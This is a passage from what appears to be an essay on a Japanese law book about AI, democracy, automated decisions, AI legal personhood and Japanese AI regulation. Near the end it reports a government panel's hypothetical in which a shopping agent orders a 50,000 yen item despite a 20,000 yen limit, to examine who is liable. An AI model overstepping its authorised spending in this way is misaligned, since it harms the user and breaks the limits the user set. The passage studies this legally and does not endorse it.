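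The chapter discusses whether this undermines the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen's view of democracy. Kelsen thought that nobody can prove one set of political values to be absolutely right, so a democracy has to let different values compete and leave the losing side free to win later. A state that decided which opinions were true would violate this principle. But a report that a candidate has been arrested is true or false whatever one's values, so Kelsen's relativism protects invented facts less than it protects unpopular opinions.

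### Helpful nudges or digital gerrymandering

Governments have looked to platforms to act as gatekeepers, and some platforms have moved suspected falsehoods lower in people's feeds. Platforms can also encourage people to vote. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder with pictures of friends who had already voted. Researchers estimated that the reminder led about 340,000 more people to vote.

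Some people regard such prompts as nudges, which steer people towards a better choice while leaving them free to refuse. Others call them digital gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing constituency boundaries to favour one party. The American lawyer Jonathan Zittrain popularised the term. In Japan, the computer scientist Yuko Sakurai (2017) used it for the manipulation of public opinion online to influence how people vote, and looked to game theory for remedies.

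The dispute is partly about who receives the reminder to vote. Suppose each of two candidates has 100,000 supporters on a platform, and a reminder brings out one extra voter in every 250. If everyone sees it, each candidate gains 400 votes and the margin stays the same. If only one candidate's supporters see it, that candidate gains 400 votes over the other, even though every message was true and nobody was under pressure. Users could not detect this, because each sees only their own screen. Even a reminder sent to everyone may favour one side if its supporters use the platform more.

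Kudo finds little in the constitution to settle whether prompts should be limited. The preamble refers to "duly elected" representatives without defining a proper election, and Article 43 requires elected members but leaves their number to statute. Lawyers therefore cannot derive a limit on prompts from the text. The decision falls to the legislature, whose members won their seats through existing campaign methods.

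Article 13's right to self-determination offers another approach. If people cannot avoid systems that steer them, they should at least be able to choose among those systems. Kudo calls this "meta self-determination". A user might choose a chronological feed, one arranged by a public broadcaster, or one without prompts to vote. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that does not rely on profiling, so part of the idea is feasible.

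Kudo acknowledges that it is unclear who would provide the alternatives, what remedy a user would have against an improper system, and whether anybody could enforce it. Most people also keep the default setting, so whoever chooses it still has most of the influence over them.

### An ideal that Japan may never have had

Yokota's study group raised the objection to both chapters that Yokota found hardest to answer. Members argued that the public sphere and the marketplace of ideas are ideals that do not match real society, or at least not Japanese society. If citizens in Japan never formed their opinions through open debate, AI cannot be destroying that debate. Most of the book's examples come from the United States, and American constitutional theory has strongly influenced its arguments.

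At the meeting, Yokota replied with Mizutani's footnote on rival AIs, which assumes the Japanese way of making laws. On rereading the minutes, Yokota saw that the members had been asking what use a constitutional ideal is when the facts contradict it, and that the reply had not addressed this.

In Kudo's account, the marketplace of ideas relies on two fictions: that individuals are strong enough to judge for themselves, and that free people will arrive at what makes them happy. Kudo accepts that neither describes real people, but argues that institutions built on them do not lose their justification as a result. Autonomy is not a natural fact, so people have to create it through institutions. Modern law has long kept the principle of autonomy while adjusting it in practice. Consumer law, for example, treats buyers as free to make contracts but lets them cancel some doorstep sales. Kudo admits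 that a world without self-determination would be very attractive, but warns that it could be worse than the contest of fakes.

Kudo's argument answers the charge that an unrealised ideal is useless. Equal votes do not depend on voters being equally well informed, and few people would abolish them on learning that voters are not. The argument is a weaker defence of the book's account of decline, because the claim in Chapter 6 that something is collapsing is a factual one, and a fiction cannot collapse in that sense. Kudo's argument also does not show that this particular ideal suits Japan.

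Eto sharpens the objection. Before social media, newspapers and broadcasters decided who could speak to the public, so the old marketplace was never very free, and talk of restoring it can conceal who held power there. Eto also thinks that reasoned debate leaves out people whose anger or style of speech does not fit it, and that democracy needs room for them too. A more modest version of Mizutani's worry still holds. The largest Japanese newspaper once sold about ten million copies a day. Its readers may never have deliberated much, but they shared the same news, and personalisation can take that away even if Japan never had an American-style public sphere.

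### AI and election rules in Japan since 2018

Japanese politicians have since tried both options that Mizutani distinguished. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI avatar that answered voters' questions, and came fifth. He then founded a party, Team Mirai, which won a seat in the upper house in July 2025 and eleven in the lower house in February 2026. In the 2025 campaign, voters could discuss the party's manifesto with a chatbot that turned their comments into proposed amendments, and people in the party decided which to accept. This use of AI as an assistant leaves room for giving reasons. In September 2025, shortly after losing every seat it contested, a smaller party called the Path to Rebirth announced that an AI would become its leader, with a human as the formal head.

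The law on false news has changed more slowly. The Information Distribution Platform Act, in force since April 2025, requires the largest platforms to publish their standards for removing posts and to respond to removal requests, in principle within a week. It is mainly for people whose rights a post has infringed, for instance by defamation, so it mostly doesn't cover an invented story about pensions, which harms no particular person. The election law has long made it a crime to publish falsehoods about a candidate in order to prevent that person's election, but prosecution usually comes after the vote. False claims on social media became a national issue in the Hyogo governor's election of November 2024. When parliament amended the election law in March 2025, mainly to deal with indecent campaign posters, it added only a commitment to consider measures on social media. None of these provisions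 covers the main problem in both chapters, which is how software chooses the posts each voter sees.

### The attention economy and "information health"

By then, opinion had turned against the internet. Until the early 2010s, according to an article in the journal 外交 (2026), many people saw it as a new public sphere that would spread democracy from below, but they now blame it for democracy's decline. Yamamoto puts much of the blame on the attention economy, in which platforms earn money by holding people's attention. He has written that the marketplace of ideas is turning into a "market of stimuli".

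In *操作と言論* (Manipulation and Speech, 2026), Yamamoto draws on American scholars who distinguish persuasion, which appeals to reason, from manipulation, which bypasses it. On this view, freedom of speech exists to protect autonomy, so a recommendation system that exploits users' weaknesses without their noticing deserves less protection than a human editor. Platforms can reply that they give people what they want. Alec Peters, one of the scholars, answers that a dog also wants the food its trainer offers, but the trainer is still in control. Yamamoto cites reports that viewing time rose by 30 to 50 per cent after platforms introduced machine learning. This shows that the systems work, but not that they manipulate users, since people would also watch more if the recommendations had simply become better.

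Yamamoto also argues that false statements of fact have no constitutional value in themselves. The law protects honest mistakes so that people are not afraid to tell the truth. He concedes that ranking speech this way could give a government an excuse to interfere, but thinks scholars should still discuss the question openly. The study group would probably have noticed that this theory, too, is American.

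Mizutani has come to a similar view of the press. In a published exchange with the constitutional lawyer Keigo Komamura, *「ジャーナリズムの法理」、その後* (2026), Mizutani says that algorithms have taken over editing and that the attention economy rewards falsehood. One remedy would be for platforms to display reliable journalism more prominently. Komamura doubts that this would be enough, because people may be losing interest in news altogether. When Google removed news from the results of 1 per cent of users in eight European countries for two and a half months, its revenue from search advertising did not change. But in a 2025 international survey, 38 per cent of people said they would turn to a trusted news organisation to check a suspicious story, while 14 per cent said they would turn to social media.

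Yamamoto's own remedy, devised with the computer scientist Fujio Toriumi, is "information health". At a University of Tokyo round table, *座談会「AIと法」* (2023), Toriumi explained that people sometimes refuse a tempting meal for the sake of their health, and might learn to do the same with information. He and Yamamoto first called their proposal a "digital diet", but dropped the name because it suggested consuming less information rather than a balanced mix. In their second version, from May 2023, they called for teaching materials and ways to measure how healthy a user's information is. The comparison with food has a weakness, because people eventually notice weight gain from a bad diet but may feel well informed even when their feed is narrow. Toriumi had built tools that showed Twitter users how one-sided their connections were and whether a few accounts were behind an apparent wave of opinion.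 The tools stopped working after Twitter became X and began charging researchers for data. Toriumi said that restarting them would cost about ten million yen a year.

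## Reasons and responsibility for AI decisions

X asked Y to explain how its system had reached its decision. People wronged by software may also want to know who made the decision and who will pay for the harm, and they may have to ask a different party for each answer. Suppose a city refuses a child a nursery place because its software ranked the family low. The official who signed the refusal made the decision, but only the software's supplier can explain the ranking. If the official broke the law through negligence, the city pays the damages.

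### The black box and automation bias

According to Yokota, Yamamoto gives two reasons why people struggle to correct a wrong prediction. The system may be a black box, meaning nobody can see or explain how it gets from data to result. Automation bias may also make its users too ready to dismiss anyone who disputes the output.

Black boxes can result from secrecy or from complexity. Y could have told X more but claimed a trade secret, and a law could force it to answer. Complexity is harder for the law to address. Hiroki Okamoto, in *AIへの法人格付与に関する私法上の覚書（2・完）* (Notes on legal personality for AI in private law), explains that in deep learning the software works out which features of the data matter, which human designers used to do. These features need not match anything a person would notice, so even a company willing to explain why it rejected somebody may be unable to.

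Yamamoto calls the darkness of AI decisions "far deeper" than that of human decisions, which can also be black boxes but rest on limited information. A recruiter who has read a short form and held one interview has only so many possible grounds for a rejection, and the applicant can guess at them. Guessing is nearly hopeless when a system draws on many kinds of data. Someone who cannot identify the ground for a low score cannot show that it is false or irrelevant. People who don't know which data count may also start to watch everything they do.

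### The duty to give reasons

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, Japanese officials must give reasons when they refuse an application (Article 8) or impose a penalty or other burden on someone (Article 14). This duty makes procedures fairer and more transparent and helps people appeal. The prologue warns that complicated algorithms may defeat these purposes.

The Supreme Court has set a demanding standard for such reasons. In June 2011 it cancelled the revocation of an architect's licence because the ministry had cited the facts and the statute without explaining how it had applied its own complicated standards for penalties. After that ruling, a city would find it hard to defend a decision if the only reason it gave the applicant was a software score of 41 out of 100.

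Technical tools that show which data affected a score may not be enough either. The legal philosopher Takehiro Ohya, in *AGIと社会と人類と* (AGI, society and humanity), distinguishes the cause of a legal decision, which explains how it came about, from the reason for it, which shows that it was right. "Your postcode lowered your score by twelve points" may be an accurate cause, but nobody would accept it as a justification for refusing a nursery place. There is also a risk that an official who simply followed the software could write a respectable justification afterwards.

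Yokota also asks who has to understand the explanation. Even if a supplier explains its system well enough for the official who uses it, the official may still be unable to explain the result to the applicant, a problem Yokota calls a double black box. Because the applicant is the one who needs to appeal, a supplier's technical briefing for the city's staff would not by itself serve the purpose of the Act.

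### The centaur model

Chapter 1 draws on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation for a remedy. Article 21 lets people object to certain uses of their data, including profiling, and the organisation must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. In his ministry slides, Yamamoto treats such rules as a form of due process that could prevent the kind of inexplicable fall X suffers.

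Yamamoto reads the two articles as requiring a "centaur" model, in which humans and AI work together to make up for each other's weaknesses. The name comes from chess, where players have teamed up with computers. He values the model because it fits respect for the individual, since a person can look at the one applicant in front of them while the software compares a million records.

The text of Article 22 is weaker than this reading, because it allows fully automated decisions when a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, people can still ask for a human to intervene, state their view and contest the result. A bank can therefore let its software refuse a loan and bring in an employee only if the customer complains.

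Automation bias also threatens the model. An official who must decide 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will probably approve most of what the software recommends. European regulators have said that the human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, but an outsider can hardly tell whether the reviewer considered the file carefully or just approved the recommendation.

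Two later rulings by the EU's Court of Justice would help X. In December 2023 it held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 it held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a company actually used their data to reach an automated decision. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. X could therefore have contested Y's reply in Europe.

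### The case for impersonal processing

Members of Yokota's study group wondered whether decisions about individuals would be better made without human involvement. They argued that where a statute fixes both the conditions and the result, impersonal processing is the ideal because it leaves no room for an official's whims. Many citizens seem to agree, preferring an AI that looks trustworthy to a person they don't trust.

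Yokota replied that some things of value cannot be expressed in numbers or handled by sorting people into groups. For this reason, administrative law sometimes requires officials to examine individual circumstances. For example, a points system for nursery places might count a parent's working hours but not whether the parent has just fled a violent partner. Supporters of AI could respond that a better system would take such circumstances into account. Yokota's point resembles the book's warning about people missing from the data, whom even a better system would overlook.

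The objection is strongest for software that only applies published rules. A program that adds up the points in a city's regulations treats everyone alike, and anyone can check its arithmetic. A system that learned its scoring from past cases is also consistent, but its scoring is not open to the same check, and it may repeat any prejudice in those cases.

The exchange led Yokota to ask what the right in Article 22 is for, and the answer affects what the law should require:

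- **Responsibility.** If the aim is to make sure somebody answers for the decision, a fully automated system could be acceptable as long as a named person or company accepted liability.
- **Judgment by humans.** If people ought to be judged by people, no improvement in the software would be enough.
- **Intelligibility.** If the aim is a decision that humans can understand, a system that explained itself well could do without a human judge.

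Yokota left the choice open. Yamamoto's emphasis on respect for the individual seems to favour human judgment, but a hurried official who sorts people by category does not respect them as individuals either.

### Self-determination and consumers

Yokota connects Takayuki Furutani's chapter on self-determination with personalised advertising. In contract law, a buyer who agrees to a purchase generally has to pay because the choice was their own. Software that predicts when someone is likely to give in makes it harder to assume that the choice was theirs.

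Japanese consumer law traditionally treated most adults as able to look after themselves and gave extra protection to groups such as minors and the elderly. Ohya describes a newer view that today's information environment can lead anyone into a rash decision. The government's Consumer Commission is working on this problem. 日本時事新聞's *AIが消費者の判断に与える影響、事前の対策を* (2026) reports that a draft outline, which the commission's expert panel discussed on 26 November 2026, concentrates on how AI affects the way consumers make decisions. The draft calls for safeguards in advance that do not depend on consumers realising they have been harmed.

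### Legal personhood for AI

Masahiro Kurita's chapter 4 is about *jinkaku*, which means both human personality and the legal capacity to hold rights and duties. Other lawyers have asked whether AI could have that capacity, so that a victim could sue it.

Ohya separates two arguments for giving AI legal personhood. The first is that the law must grant personhood to any being with the right characteristics, whatever the consequences. The second is that the law may grant it to anything when doing so is convenient. Japanese law already does this with the estate of someone who dies without known heirs. The estate automatically becomes a legal person, which stops people from simply taking the property. If an heir is found, the law treats the estate as never having been a legal person. An estate has no thoughts or wishes, so personhood granted for convenience does not depend on how intelligent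 AI is.

Okamoto agrees that the law could make AI a legal person but thinks it premature, because AI has no interests of its own. A founder could already put an AI system into a foundation that had assets worth at least three million yen and did not distribute profits. Okamoto illustrates what AI lacks with two children's stories by Nankichi Niimi. In one, a fox and a man come to understand each other, and in the other a young fox takes coins to a shop to buy mittens. Only the fox with the coins would qualify as a person in private law, because it trades for its own purposes. Until AI does the same, Okamoto regards it as a tool and would seek compensation from its owners and users.

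Okamoto wrote around 2020, when AI rarely bought anything. AI agents now buy things, but for somebody else, so his condition still excludes them.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" with a duty to compensate their victims. The French lawyer Philippe Chauviré (2025), in *AIに法的人格を付与する* (Giving AI legal personality), notes that the EU dropped the idea from its AI regulation of 2024. Chauviré doubts that victims would have gained much, because they could claim only against the AI's own assets, which somebody would have to supply. French law can already hold the user liable for misusing a thing and the designer liable for a fault in its structure. Personhood would also raise a question about ownership, since a company cannot own a person.

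### Courts and criminal law

Yokota cites Noboru Yanase's chapter on trials and Hiroki Sasakura's on criminal law in connection with procedural rights for the accused. The best-known case on such rights is *State v. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. Yamamoto lists it, with a question mark, as a possible model of due process.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting. A commercial program called COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not test the score because the company kept its method secret. He also argued that the score described groups of offenders rather than him, which closely resembles Yamamoto's objection to judging a person by a segment.

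The court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider such a score but may not use it to decide whether or how long to imprison someone, and must have independent grounds for the sentence. Reports containing scores must warn judges that the method is secret and relies on group data. Loomis could check the answers entered into the program, but not how it weighed them. The ruling leaves the decision to the judge and allows the method to stay secret, so it relies on judges not to be swayed by a score they have already seen.

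Psychological research in Japan gives some reason for hope. Tomohiro Ioku (2025), in *法とAIの心理学* (The psychology of law and AI), describes a study in which an AI and a human judge proposed different sentences. People acting as lay judges did not side with either one, and gave more weight to mitigating circumstances. However, they had two proposals to compare, whereas a judge given a single risk score has no alternative to compare it with.

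Ioku and colleagues also showed people five-minute films of a criminal trial with a human or an AI judge, who either expressed empathy or did not. Empathy increased trust in both. Expressing empathy could therefore make an AI judge more acceptable without improving its judgments, and defendants would still need reasons they could challenge on appeal.

Ohya points out that punishment works on humans because they can suffer and have limited lives, so prison takes something from them. An AI that does not die or feel pain would lose nothing comparable. Before giving an AI rights, lawmakers would need to find a sanction that mattered to it.

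### The AI Promotion Act and AI agents

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, the country's first general law on AI, in May 2025. Two of the book's contributors, Kudo and Ikegai, belonged to the study group that helped prepare it, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回） 合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). The Act mainly encourages AI research and use. It asks businesses to cooperate with government policy, and lets the government investigate and give advice in cases where AI has infringed people's rights. It has no penalties and gives people no right to reasons or to a human decision.

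On 22 October 2026, the chief cabinet secretary told ministers to review the Act and related laws so that people can trust AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026).

On 24 November, a panel under the same council began work on contracts made by AI agents. JIPDEC's *AIエージェントの実用化に向けた論点の整理* (2026) explains that an agent receives a goal, plans the steps and carries them out with other software, sometimes including a purchase. 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026) describes the panel's test case. A customer tells a shopping agent to buy one pair of earphones for no more than 20,000 yen and lets it make payments. The agent orders a product for 50,000 yen, and the shop accepts the order. One company developed the ordering function and another provides the agent.

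If C had sent a human agent, the Civil Code would supply an answer. Article 99 binds people to contracts that an agent makes for them within the agent's authority. Under Article 110, C might also have to pay for an unauthorised purchase if the shop had good reason to believe that the agent had permission. But AI has no legal personality, so these rules do not clearly apply. The panel's papers list possible duties for each party, such as safe design for the developer, clear explanations for the provider and control of payment permissions for C, but they do not say who pays.

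The papers assume that humans bear final responsibility, and call it a "responsibility gap" when nobody does. Black-box AI makes such gaps more likely because victims may be unable to prove what caused their loss. The panel is considering activity logs, insurance, accident investigations and the use of product liability law, which currently covers physical goods but not standalone software. It will continue this work in 2027.

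The panel also discussed draft principles for regulatory reform. The state would in principle use AI wherever it had confirmed that AI was at least as accurate and safe as humans. Services would tell users that AI was involved and let them ask for human help or a remedy when necessary. Officials would also look for rules that require human involvement without good reason. These principles resemble the loan example under Article 22, where the software decides and a person steps in after a complaint. Yamamoto's objection to judging people by segment would still apply, no matter how accurate the software was.
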